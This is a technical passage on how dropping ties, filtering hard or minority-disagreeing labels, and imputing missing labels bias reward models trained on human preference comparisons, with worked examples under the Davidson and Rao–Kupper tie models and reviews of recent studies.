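$$P(y_1 \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{D}, \quad P(y_2 \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{-d}}{D}, \quad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu e^{-d/2}}{D}, \qquad D = 1 + e^{-d} + 2\nu e^{-d/2}.$$

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain that Davidson based the formula on two requirements. The odds of a win against a loss had to equal the ratio of the two answers' strengths, $e^{r(x,y_1)}/e^{r(x,y_2)}$, and the chance of a tie had to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning.

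Dividing the first probability by the second cancels $D$ and leaves $e^{d}$, so when a developer drops the ties, the log-odds of a win among the remaining comparisons are exactly $d$. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, list this as one of the model's two attractive properties. The other is that ties are most likely when competitors are equally strong.

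Dropping ties is therefore ignorable under Davidson's model, in the sense that it causes no bias. This holds even if some answers tie more often than others. Butler and Whelan describe a version that gives each competitor its own tendency to tie, since some chess players draw more often than others even against opponents of similar strength. The extra parameters appear only in the tie term and in $D$, so they cancel too.

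Rao and Kupper's model of 1967 starts from perception. A judge senses the gap $d$ plus some random noise and calls a tie if the result is too small to notice, meaning closer to zero than a threshold $\alpha$. With Bradley–Terry's usual noise, and with $\nu = e^{\alpha}$,

$$P(y_1 \text{ wins}) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(y_2 \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-d - \alpha),$$

and the rest of the probability goes to ties. Now the log-odds among wins and losses are

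$$\log\frac{P(y_1 \text{ wins})}{P(y_2 \text{ wins})} = d + \log\frac{1 + \nu e^{d}}{\nu + e^{d}}.$$

If $y_1$ is better and ties are possible ($d > 0$ and $\nu > 1$), the last term is positive, so the gap estimated from the remaining comparisons is too large. The error grows with $d$ but stays below $\log \nu$.

### A reward gap of 1

Suppose the true gap is 1. Chen and colleagues set $\nu$ to 1 in Davidson's model and 3 in Rao and Kupper's, so that two equally good answers tie half the time. The same values give these results:

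| | Davidson, $\nu = 1$ | Rao–Kupper, $\nu = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer wins | 38.7% | 47.5% |
| Tie | 47.0% | 41.5% |
| Worse answer wins | 14.3% | 10.9% |
| Better answer's share once ties are gone | 73.1% | 81.3% |
| Gap implied by wins and losses | 1.00 | 1.47 |

The Rao–Kupper column is a case of selection on $Y$. If the judges had to choose and followed any slight difference they sensed, 73.1% would pick the better answer and 26.9% the worse one. The threshold turns 35% of the votes for the better answer into ties, but 59% of the votes for the worse one, because people who prefer the less popular answer tend to find the choice closer. Votes for the better answer are therefore 1.60 times as likely to remain after ties are dropped, and the logarithm of 1.60 is the extra 0.47.

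The exaggeration is uneven. With $\nu = 3$, true gaps of 0.2, 1, 2 and 4 become about 0.30, 1.47, 2.80 and 5.05, so small gaps grow by about half and large ones by a little over 1 point. The better answer in each pair still comes out ahead, but the gaps are no longer additive. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, the remaining votes imply that A leads C by 2.94 when we add the two steps, but by 2.80 when we compare A with C directly. No set of rewards matches all three gaps, so the fit can only approximate them.

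A developer can't tell from wins and losses alone which model holds. An 81.3% win rate fits a true gap of 1.47 under Davidson and 1 under Rao–Kupper. The mismatch between 2.94 and 2.80 could in principle help distinguish the models, but it corresponds to win rates of 95.0% and 94.3%, and any other departure from Bradley–Terry could produce it.

Counting the ties for a single pair can't show which model is right, because each model has two adjustable numbers, the gap and $\nu$, which can reproduce any split between wins, ties and losses. A developer would need tie counts for many pairs that share the same $\nu$. Alternatively, the developer could show the same pairs to two random groups of raters and let only one group call ties. If that group's decided votes split the same way as the other group's forced votes, dropping ties is harmless.

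Dropping ties can also make an answer look unbeatable. Butler and Whelan cite a 1957 result that Bradley–Terry estimates are finite only if no group of competitors has won every comparison with the rest. If an answer has five wins, five ties and no losses against another, dropping the ties makes its estimated lead infinite. In a reward model, shared parameters and limited training keep the lead finite, but the remaining votes no longer limit it.

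### Experiments from 2024

Some interfaces have no tie button, so people who see no difference must still choose. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derived the resulting bias under the Rao–Kupper model, assuming that such people choose at random. In the example above, the better answer would get its original 47.5% plus half of the ties, for a total of 68.3%. This implies a gap of 0.77 instead of the true 1, so forced choices shrink the gap, whereas dropping ties widens it. Under Davidson's model with $\nu = 1$, random choices would halve the true gap to 0.5.

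This result depends on the assumption that judges choose at random when forced to vote. If they instead follow the slight difference they sense, as Rao and Kupper's account allows, forced votes split 73 to 27 and the implied gap is exactly 1. To correct a dataset, a developer therefore needs to know whether annotators could call a tie and, if they couldn't, how they chose.

Liu, Ge and Zhu subtracted the predicted bias during training on Anthropic's public comparisons. With $\nu$ set to 5, a very small model's accuracy at predicting the preferred answer rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. Excluding cases the judges called ties, a larger model with 2.8 billion parameters beat ordinary DPO in 55.8% of cases according to one judge model and 53.7% according to another.

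They had no human data with ties, which they name as their main limitation. Instead, they asked two language models to find ties among more than 160,000 comparisons. Llama 3 found 847 and Qwen2 found 3,553. This fourfold difference suggests that neither count is a good guide to what people would have called a tie.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of putting ties back into DPO's training data. For translation into English from Chinese and French, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. For summarization, they started from human comparisons without tie labels and trained DPO on all of them. They then treated the pair with the smallest learned gap for each prompt as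 a tie. These ties made up about 15% of the data.

Adding ties to ordinary DPO made it slightly worse. The best win rate against human-written summaries, as judged by a reward model, fell from 71.5% to 69.5%. In Chinese–English translation, the best BLEURT score fell from 67.1 to 66.6, compared with 61.6 before DPO. The translation scores exclude a run that scored 67.7 by writing translations three times too long. Results like these support the common practice of training only on clear preferences.

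The researchers then replaced the Bradley–Terry formula in DPO's loss with Davidson's or Rao and Kupper's. With either formula, training widens the reward gap on clear pairs and pulls it towards zero on ties. When trained with ties, the Rao–Kupper variant matched the score of 67.1 that ordinary DPO reached without them, and it stayed closer to the starting model. Its KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have shifted, was 11.7, compared with 29.0 for ordinary DPO. In summarization, at a KL divergence of about 10, the Davidson variant won 67.2% of comparisons and ordinary DPO won 63.7%. With only 256 test summaries, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

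The French–English results are less favourable to the new variants. At one setting ($\beta = 1$), the Rao–Kupper variant produced translations 1.5 times as long as the references and scored 26.1 on BLEU, which counts overlapping words. Ordinary DPO without ties produced translations of the right length and scored 38.6. Their BLEURT scores were almost equal, so BLEURT alone would not have revealed the problem.

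Ties limit how much DPO training changes a model because of the formula that links DPO's rewards to probabilities. If people split evenly between two answers, the reward gap is zero, and the trained model should keep the ratio of the two answers' probabilities where it was before training.

The researchers kept 3,980 tied pairs of translations out of training. BLEURT rated the two translations in each pair about equally, but ordinary DPO, trained without ties, strongly favoured one of them in almost every pair. Its reward gaps averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of about 13. The Rao–Kupper variant, trained with ties, reduced the standard deviation to 1.3. A reward learned only from clear preferences can therefore give very different scores to answers of similar quality.

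In these experiments, however, BLEURT or a trained model picked the tied pairs, so we can't tell from the results whether dropping the ties that people report removes more votes for one answer than for the other. Chen and colleagues wrote in September 2024 that no substantial preference dataset had annotated ties. Two months later, *TODO* (2024) proposed another version of DPO for three-way preferences.

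### Ties that people reported

Larger sets of human ties are now available. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 160,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer or declare a draw. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws.

Rating systems usually treat a draw as a sign that two models are equal and move their ratings closer together. When Tang and colleagues skipped these updates, predictions of later votes, including draws, improved by a relative 0.5% to 3.0%, depending on the rating system. Skipping the same number of votes at random made no difference.

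This is evidence for dropping ties only if the alternative is to count each one as half a win and half a loss. Counting ties this way shrinks gaps just as random forced choices do. Butler and Whelan think it can work well for estimating competitors' strengths, but not for estimating probabilities. TrueSkill, a rating system with a threshold for draws much like Rao and Kupper's, gained least from skipping draws.

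Using GPT-4.1's difficulty ratings for 3,000 questions, Tang and colleagues found that draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest ones. The ratio was similar, 1.35, for the most objective questions. The difference between the two models' overall ratings hardly affected the chance of a draw. This is consistent with the classical models if we apply them to answers instead of whole systems. A strong model and a weak one can both name the capital of France correctly, which leaves no gap between their answers. Dropping ties therefore removes a larger share of easy, factual questions than of others.

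Lee (2026) also used Chatbot Arena votes in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* and reported that ties cluster where the margin between two language models is small. This fits poorly with Tang and colleagues' finding. Lee also found that dropping ties gave larger margins than other ways of handling them. This result can't distinguish between the two classical models, because counting a tie as half a win shrinks the margin under both.

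Lee drops ties on purpose, as a best case, since a tie gives no hint about which model is better. Rao and Kupper argued in 1967 that a paired-comparison model without ties throws information away. The two positions are compatible because a tie reveals quite a lot about how far apart two answers are in quality, even though it reveals almost nothing about which is better. A reward model needs that information because it has to estimate the size of the difference, whereas Lee wanted to know how many votes it takes to detect one.

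Neither study was designed to compare Davidson's model with Rao and Kupper's on the same votes, so it is unclear which better describes how people behave. The choice still comes up in new work. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a training method in which a model's arguments about moral questions compete in a tournament. Because the tournament produces ties, the method uses the Rao–Kupper formula, with a correction that stops an undefeated argument's score from growing without limit.

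### Removing hard comparisons

A tie is a person's own report that a choice was close. Some researchers instead use a model to identify hard comparisons, and drop them even if the person had a clear preference.

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how hard each comparison was to learn. They split a dataset in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and measured each model's loss on the half it had not seen. They did this for three random splits and treated comparisons with a high average loss as hard. The ranking was stable, with four different models learning 300 test comparisons in much the same order across 40 training runs.

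Selective DPO trains only on the easiest half of the comparisons. Its main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares the trained model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Test | Model | Ordinary DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | Mistral-7B | 12.5% | 28.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | Llama-3-8B | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | Mistral-7B | 10.4% | 17.0% |
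| Arena-Hard, win rate | Llama-3-8B | 15.9% | 24.1% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Mistral-7B | 30.4% | 14.5% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Llama-3-8B | 54.8% | 48.8% |

The AlpacaEval gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the 50% cut-off after seeing results on the same prompts, scored by a different judge. Scores on Arena-Hard, which uses different prompts, also improved clearly. The researchers note that Selective DPO tends to produce longer answers.

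Gao and colleagues argue that small models can't learn from hard comparisons. In support, they found that the best share of the data to keep rose with model size, from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion. If the trend continues, there is less reason to drop hard comparisons when training the largest models.

They also considered whether the hard comparisons were mislabelled. Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% didn't help, so they concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause. But this result rules out only a very high error rate. If a third of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would make two thirds wrong. The researchers themselves think two of the three hardest examples that the paper prints are mislabelled.

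Other hard comparisons had correct labels and needed skills such as long addition or translation from Japanese to Filipino. Dropping them cut Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K by more than half, partly because the model stopped giving answers in the required format. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6%.

Loss rises when two answers are close, but also when the label contradicts the models. A filter that used only the size of the gap between the answers, calculated from the text, would select on $X$ and could do harm only by changing the mix of pairs.

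### Easy or hard?

Studies disagree about which comparisons to keep. *Less is More* (2025) favours pairs with large gaps, on the grounds that noisy data shrink the parameters that DPO learns. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports better results from the pairs with the smallest gaps, using only 10% of each of four datasets, one of which had human labels. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) also favours hard examples, but it defines a hard prompt as one the starting model usually fails at, which doesn't require a pair of answers.

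The studies conflict partly because each estimates gaps with its own imperfect model. A small estimated gap may mean that two answers are equally good, that the model can't tell them apart, or that the label is wrong. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this problem by assuming an oracle, a reward model whose scores they treat as the truth. They define difficulty as the gap between the oracle's scores for the chosen and rejected answers.

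The researchers compared easy and hard pairs for training reward models, for DPO and for GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. Easier pairs consistently gave better results, especially for smaller starting models, and the advantage remained when they added noise to the reward estimates. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the training compute.

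The oracle makes this a cleaner test of difficulty than the earlier ones. But because a single set of scores defines what is better, the test can't represent disagreement between people. Real annotators may hold firm but opposite views on a close pair.

The result is statistically surprising, because close pairs should be the most useful for measuring rewards. Under Bradley–Terry, one vote on a pair with a true reward gap of 0 carries about 5.5 times as much information about that gap as one vote on a pair with a gap of 3, where about 95% of people agree and another vote in the same direction adds little.

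But the experiments judged the trained models mostly by how well they performed, which depends less on small gaps between answers. A model loses almost nothing by picking the worse of two nearly equal answers, but users notice when the answers are very different. Training on easy pairs concentrates a small model's limited capacity on avoiding the mistakes users notice.

### Why a better model can have a biased reward

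This is a good case for dropping hard comparisons if the goal is a useful assistant on a limited budget. Although dropping them adds some bias, the reduction in noise can make an estimate more accurate overall. However, a higher benchmark score doesn't show that the learned reward matches people's preferences, and there are specific reasons why the score can be higher without a closer match.

Adjusting $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, can cancel some kinds of bias in the learned reward, because the best model under the training objective depends only on the reward divided by $\beta$. If dropping ties multiplied every reward gap by 1.5, a developer could multiply $\beta$ by 1.5 and get exactly the same model as without the bias. Developers who tune $\beta$ for the best benchmark score would make this correction without knowing that the reward was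 biased.

A wider reward gap can change the trained model a lot if $\beta$ stays the same. In DPO, a gap of $d$ multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse by $e^{d/\beta}$, relative to the starting model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, widening the gap from 1 to 1.47 raises those odds by a further factor of about 110.

The size of the gaps also matters when a developer combines rewards. Suppose a developer adds the scores of two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. If the developer dropped ties only from the helpfulness data, and the Rao–Kupper model with $\nu = 3$ holds, helpfulness would get up to 1.5 times its intended weight. Dropping the ties would not change how either model ranks any pair of answers when used alone.

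Benchmarks have another weakness as evidence of what people prefer. In Gao and colleagues' main experiments, models both supplied the preference labels and judged the results. A filter that made the training data agree more closely with the judge model's ratings would raise the score whether or not people agreed with those ratings.

A fairer test would use human comparisons that the developer set aside before any filtering, with the ties and hard cases still in. It would check whether the reward model correctly predicts the share of people who prefer each answer, as well as whether it picks the right winner. In the Rao–Kupper example, a reward model trained without ties picks the right winner but predicts that 81% of people would choose that answer if they had to pick one, when the true figure is 73%.

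## What happens when labels that disagree with a majority or a model are removed?

Rules that drop ties treat votes for either answer the same way. Other filters delete labels that conflict with the verdict of the other annotators or of a judge model. Developers usually regard the deleted labels as mistakes. If they are the sincere choices of a minority, deleting them changes the quantity that the reward model is supposed to estimate.

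### The size of the shift

If a filter keeps a fraction $a$ of the labels that favor answer A and a fraction $b$ of the labels that favor answer B, it adds $\log(a/b)$ to the learned reward gap between A and B.

In the 1,000-comparison example, the true gap is 0.41, and the judge model's retention rates of 95% and 40% add $\log(0.95/0.40)$, or 0.86. The longer answer's share therefore rises from 60% to 78.1%, and the implied gap rises from 0.41 to 1.27.

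Collecting more data and filtering it the same way would only make the developer more confident in the wrong estimate. With the 730 retained labels, the 95% confidence interval for the longer answer's share runs from about 75% to 81%. If the developer collected a million comparisons and applied the same filter, the interval would shrink to between 78.0% and 78.2%.

A filter can also reverse the result. If the judge model favoured shorter answers just as strongly, it would keep 240 labels for the longer answer and 380 for the shorter, so the less popular answer would win. If the majority's share is $p$, the result reverses whenever the filter keeps the minority's labels at more than $p/(1-p)$ times the rate of the majority's. In this case, that threshold is 1.5.

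Filtering labels by majority vote can have the same effect as filtering them with a judge model. Suppose a developer collects several votes on each comparison, deletes the minority votes and trains on the majority's choice. If 60% of people prefer the longer answer, it wins 65% of comparisons with three voters, 68% with five, 79% with 15 and 98% with 101. Adding annotators makes the majority verdict more reliable, but it also leaves less evidence in the training data that 40% of people disagree.

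### How a judge's taste enters the reward

The added term takes a simple form if the filter keeps each label with the probability that the judge model itself assigns to that label. Write $t(x,y)$ for the judge's score. Then $a/b = e^{t(x,y_1)-t(x,y_2)}$, and the log-odds among the retained labels are

$$\big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big] + \big[t(x,y_1) - t(x,y_2)\big].$$

A reward model fitted to these labels learns $r + t$, the sum of people's reward and the judge's. If the judge favors long answers, the new reward model will too. The retained labels still follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so a good fit does not rule out this bias.

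Filtering with a more accurate judge still exaggerates the majority's preference. If the judge has learned people's rewards perfectly, $t = r$ and the new model learns $2r$, which turns a 60–40 split into 69–31. Accuracy doesn't fix filters that rank labels by their loss either, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives the label. A model that correctly predicts a 60–40 split assigns a loss of 0.51 to each vote for the popular answer and 0.92 to each vote for the other. Deleting the labels with the highest loss therefore removes the minority's votes first, even if they are sincere.

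Real reward models often favour one answer more strongly than people do. In a study of why annotators disagree, Zhang and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading public reward model in 2024. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the model gave its favoured answer an average probability of 76%, compared with 84% on pairs where annotators agreed.

The shift can grow with each round if the developer uses the new reward model to filter the next batch. In the example, suppose the first model, which has learned a gap of 1.27, filters a fresh batch, again split 60–40, by keeping each label with the probability the model assigns to it. The longer answer's share of the kept labels rises to 84%. If a model trained on those labels filters the next batch in the same way, the share rises to 89%, and after another round it reaches 92%. Each round adds the true gap of 0.41 to the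 learned gap, which has no upper limit. If the developer had kept using the original judge on fresh batches, the error would have stayed the same size.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, call this problem confirmation bias, in which a model that picks its own training data keeps the labels that fit its current errors. Their remedy, Collaborative Reward Modeling, trains two reward models side by side. From each batch, each model picks the 70% or 80% of comparisons with the lowest loss, and the other model trains on them. Both models also work through the data from easy comparisons to hard ones.

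The researchers trained on Anthropic's public comparisons, and in some runs they first reversed 20% or 40% of the labels at random. They then measured accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is designated as better.

| Training method | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| One model, easy to hard, no filter | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
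| One model that filters its own data | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| Two models that filter for each other | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

Self-filtering beat standard training, but at every noise level it did worse than ordering the data without filtering it. This is good evidence that a second model helps against random errors. When the researchers reversed 40% of the labels, reversed labels made up 83% of the 40% with the highest loss.

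Unlike random reversals, however, minority preferences usually have a pattern that a model can learn. Two models that learn from the same comparisons will both learn the majority's preferences, so they are likely to delete the same minority votes. Exchanging data is unlikely to prevent this, because it protects the models only from errors they don't share.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

A developer might try to avoid this by judging annotators on whether they contradict themselves rather than others. Ghafouri and colleagues examined what such a filter would do, using ratings from PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, people scored models' answers in conversation. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

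Ghafouri and colleagues measured how common inconsistency is by looking for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated at least 15 points apart. They found 136 such pairs among 683 candidates in PRISM (20%) and 240 among 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The PRISM count includes some legitimate differences, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical answers. In 44 cases the prompt, answer and model were all the same, yet the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, one person rated two requests for ways around a reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0, though the requests differed only in wording.

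The filtering result depends on another measure. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept the themes on which all three agreed. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance of an equal number of that person's ratings drawn at random. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary about as much within a theme as across all prompts. The researchers then split the annotators at the median ratio.

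The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract presents this gap as the shift that filtering causes, but filtering shifts the mean by less. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one raises the overall mean by about 6.6 points, half the gap.

The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The paper's headline figure is 18.6% of prompts, but 17 of 150 is 11.3%, and the appendix gives no other denominator. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of 150, which may be where the headline figure comes from.

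Either figure is large enough to show that excluding annotators skews the data. The people this quality check would remove are more lenient than the rest, so removing them makes the data stricter. The size of the effect will not carry over to ordinary datasets, though, because Li and colleagues aimed to place 64% of their prompts in the three middle levels of harm, where a few votes can change the verdict. Removing a random half of the annotators would also have flipped some verdicts by chance, and the comparison doesn't subtract these.

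The experiment doesn't show whether the verdict is nearer the truth with or without the lenient annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a low ratio as a sign of valid preferences, but the ratio is also higher for people who draw distinctions within a theme. Someone who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm has a lower variance for that theme, and a higher average rating, than someone who rates a cautious question about self-harm at 20 and a dangerous one at 90. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. The researchers leave open whether filtering on their measure would improve a reward model.

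Checking the mix of remaining annotators would probably not reveal a loss of lenient ratings. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predict inconsistency. A developer could therefore remove the inconsistent half of the annotators, confirm that the rest had much the same mix of ages, incomes and politics, and still have lost many of the lenient ratings.

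### Can agreement vindicate a filter?

With some filters, most of the removed labels are wrong. Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) describe one such filter in *PADMÉ*, for data that tests language models as judges of customer-service agents. They had an agent do the same task twice, with instructions to do it at two different levels of quality, such as warmly and coldly when the criterion was friendliness. They labeled the run that was meant to be better as the better one. Two small judge models then compared the runs in turn, and the pair was removed if either model disagreed with the label.

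Six people, in two panels of three, judged 150 of the pairs, including those that the judge models had vetoed. The share of labels that matched the panel's majority rose from 73.3% before filtering to 84.2% after the first judge and 84.6% after the second. Working back from the published percentages gives these counts:

| Pairs | Majority agreed with the label | Majority disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
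| Before filtering | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| First judge removed | 14 | 22 | 36 |
| Second judge removed | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Retained | 88 | 16 | 104 |

The filter kept 80% of the labels that people agreed with and 40% of those they didn't. That doubled the odds that a label was right, from 2.75 to 5.5, as the formula for $\log(a/b)$ predicts. Selection is useful here because it separates right labels from wrong ones. But all of the improvement came from the first judge, since the second removed eight labels that people agreed with and only two that they didn't.

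A filter could also raise agreement by keeping only easy pairs. Chang and colleagues checked for this by asking the annotators how sure they were. Average confidence rose only from 1.49 to 1.51 on a 0-to-2 scale, but so few pairs were removed that the study could not have detected a difference smaller than about 0.2 between removed and retained pairs. The annotators' agreement with one another also hardly rose.

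This is better evidence than most filters have, but the labels are unusual. They came from the agent's instructions, so deleting one doesn't remove any person's opinion. The reference is also fairly weak, because the three people on a panel were unanimous on only 51% of pairs and all six panelists worked for the same company as the researchers.

The test is informative because people judged the vetoed pairs and the filter never used their votes. Agreement on retained data alone can't show that a filter works. In the 1,000 comparisons, a judge that always prefers the longer answer agrees with 60% of the collected labels and 78% of the retained ones. If it deleted all 400 labels for the shorter answer, it would agree with 100% of the rest. Chang and colleagues could not have learned that almost half of the labels removed in PADMÉ were good if people had judged only the 104 surviving pairs,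 even if those people were independent.

Many evaluations test only the final trained model. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways to clean preference data on four datasets. The most successful method deleted a label if at least four of six public reward models scored the rejected answer higher. With Llama-3-8B as the starting model, a separate reward model gave the resulting answers the highest average score on all four datasets. On Anthropic's comparisons, the method raised the score for all five starting models tested.

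On HelpSteer2 it clearly raised the score for only one of the five, made almost no difference for another and lowered it for three. NVIDIA had already removed the comparisons with the most disagreement from that dataset, which may have left the committee less to correct. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 comparisons that the committee had flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as bare greetings or vague questions, and some of the labels were correct. Part of the benefit may therefore come from removing bad prompts, which a developer could do without looking at the labels.

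A model scored the results, as in the tests of Selective DPO, and its preferences may match the committee's. Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without a ground truth, they can't measure how many good labels each method deletes.

### Mistake or minority preference?

The argument for deleting labels that contradict a majority or a good model is that annotators make mistakes. They click the wrong button, miss a factual error or skim. Zhang, Jing and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 40% of the comparisons in public datasets are corrupt, and some of the high-loss comparisons they print are hard to defend. In one, two models were asked what "antisocial" means, and the reply that said it didn't understand the question was labelled better than the one that explained the word.

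Another label on their list favours advice on where to hide evidence over a refusal to help. The researchers suggest that such labels may contradict human values. But people disagree about when a model should refuse, and this annotator may have really preferred the advice. Contradiction alone is a poor measure of error, since 40% of labels in the 1,000 comparisons contradict the majority and all of them are accurate.

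*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts a label as an error if the annotator's reason for it is invalid, and as genuine variation otherwise. Better training and clearer guidelines can reduce errors, but they should not remove variation. However, a stored label doesn't include its reason. If 600 votes go to the longer answer and 400 to the shorter one, they could come from a population whose preferences are split 60–40, or from one in which everyone prefers the longer answer but picks the shorter one by mistake 40% of the time.

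Asking the same people again would show whether the 400 votes for the shorter answer were random slips or sincere, settled preferences. If they were slips, about 240 of those people would switch to the longer answer the second time. If they were settled preferences, nearly all 400 would vote the same way again. People with no preference would switch about half the time, so the test identifies settled preferences much better than it separates carelessness from indifference.

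Repeat labels are cheap to collect while a project is running. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, preferably in a later session, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds \$250 to a \$5,000 budget.

Repetition doesn't catch an annotator who misreads the instructions the same way each time, so a developer also needs the annotator's reasons. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, for 500 pairs of sentences. They wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label they gave, 1,933 in all, and a second round tested whether the labels and explanations were valid. The same approach would work for preferences. A developer could keep a label explained by "the shorter answer got to the point" and delete one explained by "the longer answer had the date wrong" if the date was right.

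Highlighting the relevant words is an easier way to record a reason. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) used highlights from HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators labelled online posts and marked the words that justified the label. On a scale from 0 to 1, two annotators' highlights overlapped by an average of 0.586 when they disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, and 0.568 when they agreed. This similarity suggests that the dissenters used a different threshold for hate rather than misreading the posts, though some may have had no firm view of where the threshold should be.

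Information about annotators can also help separate noise from real disagreement, if people with similar backgrounds dissent in similar ways. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) proposes a statistical model that uses annotators' backgrounds to remove noise while keeping systematic disagreement between groups. On synthetic data, the model recovered the true labels better than traditional methods of combining votes. But it can only protect preferences that follow the recorded backgrounds. In PluriHarms, annotators' traits explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits. These figures understate how much traits matter to disagreement, because most of the variance is between prompts. Even so, much of the disagreement could be personal taste that such a model would class as noise.

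Each of these methods needs more than one label per comparison, repeated judgments from the same person, or a record of the annotator's reasons. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* points out that major public preference datasets, including Anthropic's, have only one annotator per comparison or a single consensus label. To find out whether a filter deletes mistakes or minority preferences from such a dataset, a developer has to ask people to judge the deleted comparisons again.

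## What happens when a model supplies the missing label?

Asking people to judge deleted comparisons again costs money, so some developers have a model label them instead. The model's label $\tilde Y$ replaces the human label $Y$, while the prompt and both answers stay the same because new answers would create a different comparison. Statisticians have worked out when such imputation helps, but it can also do more harm than leaving the label missing.

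### When a replacement label is valid

A replacement label is valid if, for each kind of comparison, the model favours each answer as often as people do among the discards:

$$P(\tilde Y = 1 \mid X, R=0) = P(Y=1 \mid X, R=0).$$

The model only has to match how often people prefer each answer, not guess each person's vote. If 11% of people prefer the longer answer in some type of discarded comparison, the model only has to pick the longer answer in 11% of those comparisons.

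Under MAR, people's preferences given $X$ are the same among the discarded comparisons as among the retained ones, so a model can learn them from the retained labels. Under MNAR they differ, and a model that fits the retained labels perfectly can still be wrong about the discards. In the 1,000-comparison example, 78.1% of the retained labels favour the longer answer, but only 30 of the 270 discarded labels (11.1%) do. A model that fit the retained labels perfectly would label 211 of the 270 discards as favouring the longer answer, so the share of labels favouring the longer answer in the completed dataset would still be 78.1%.

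When a model replaces discarded labels, the error in the completed dataset's preference share is the fraction of labels replaced times the difference between the model's share and people's share among the discards. Dropping the discards gives the same share as filling them in at the retained rate. Replacing them is therefore more accurate than dropping them only if the model's share is closer than the retained share to people's share among the discards. A judge model's accuracy on retained comparisons can't establish this.

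### Filling a gap once or several times

Single imputation fills each gap once, and the obvious choice is the likelier answer. Suppose the 270 labels in the example had gone missing at random, so that the filter adds no bias. Of the 730 that remain, 438 favour the longer answer. Suppose also that the model estimates the true 60–40 split exactly. Filling every gap with the likelier answer then gives all 270 labels to the longer one and raises its share to 70.8%. The implied reward gap more than doubles, from 0.41 to 0.89. A standard 95% confidence interval for the share runs from 68.0% to 73.6%, which excludes the true value of 60%.

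Drawing each missing label at random, with a 60% chance for the longer answer, removes this bias on average. But if we use only one set of draws, we still count 270 guesses as votes. That makes the standard error from the usual formula too small, at 1.55 percentage points instead of the 1.81 that the 730 real votes justify.

Multiple imputation corrects the standard error. The analyst fills the gaps several times with fresh draws and runs the same analysis on each completed dataset. Rubin's rules, which he published in 1987, then combine the results. The final estimate is the average of the separate estimates. Its variance is the average variance within the datasets plus the variance between their estimates, with a small addition because the number of datasets is limited. Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, writes the total as

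$$T = \bar U + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right) B,$$

where $\bar U$ is the variance within datasets, $B$ the variance between them and $m$ the number of datasets.

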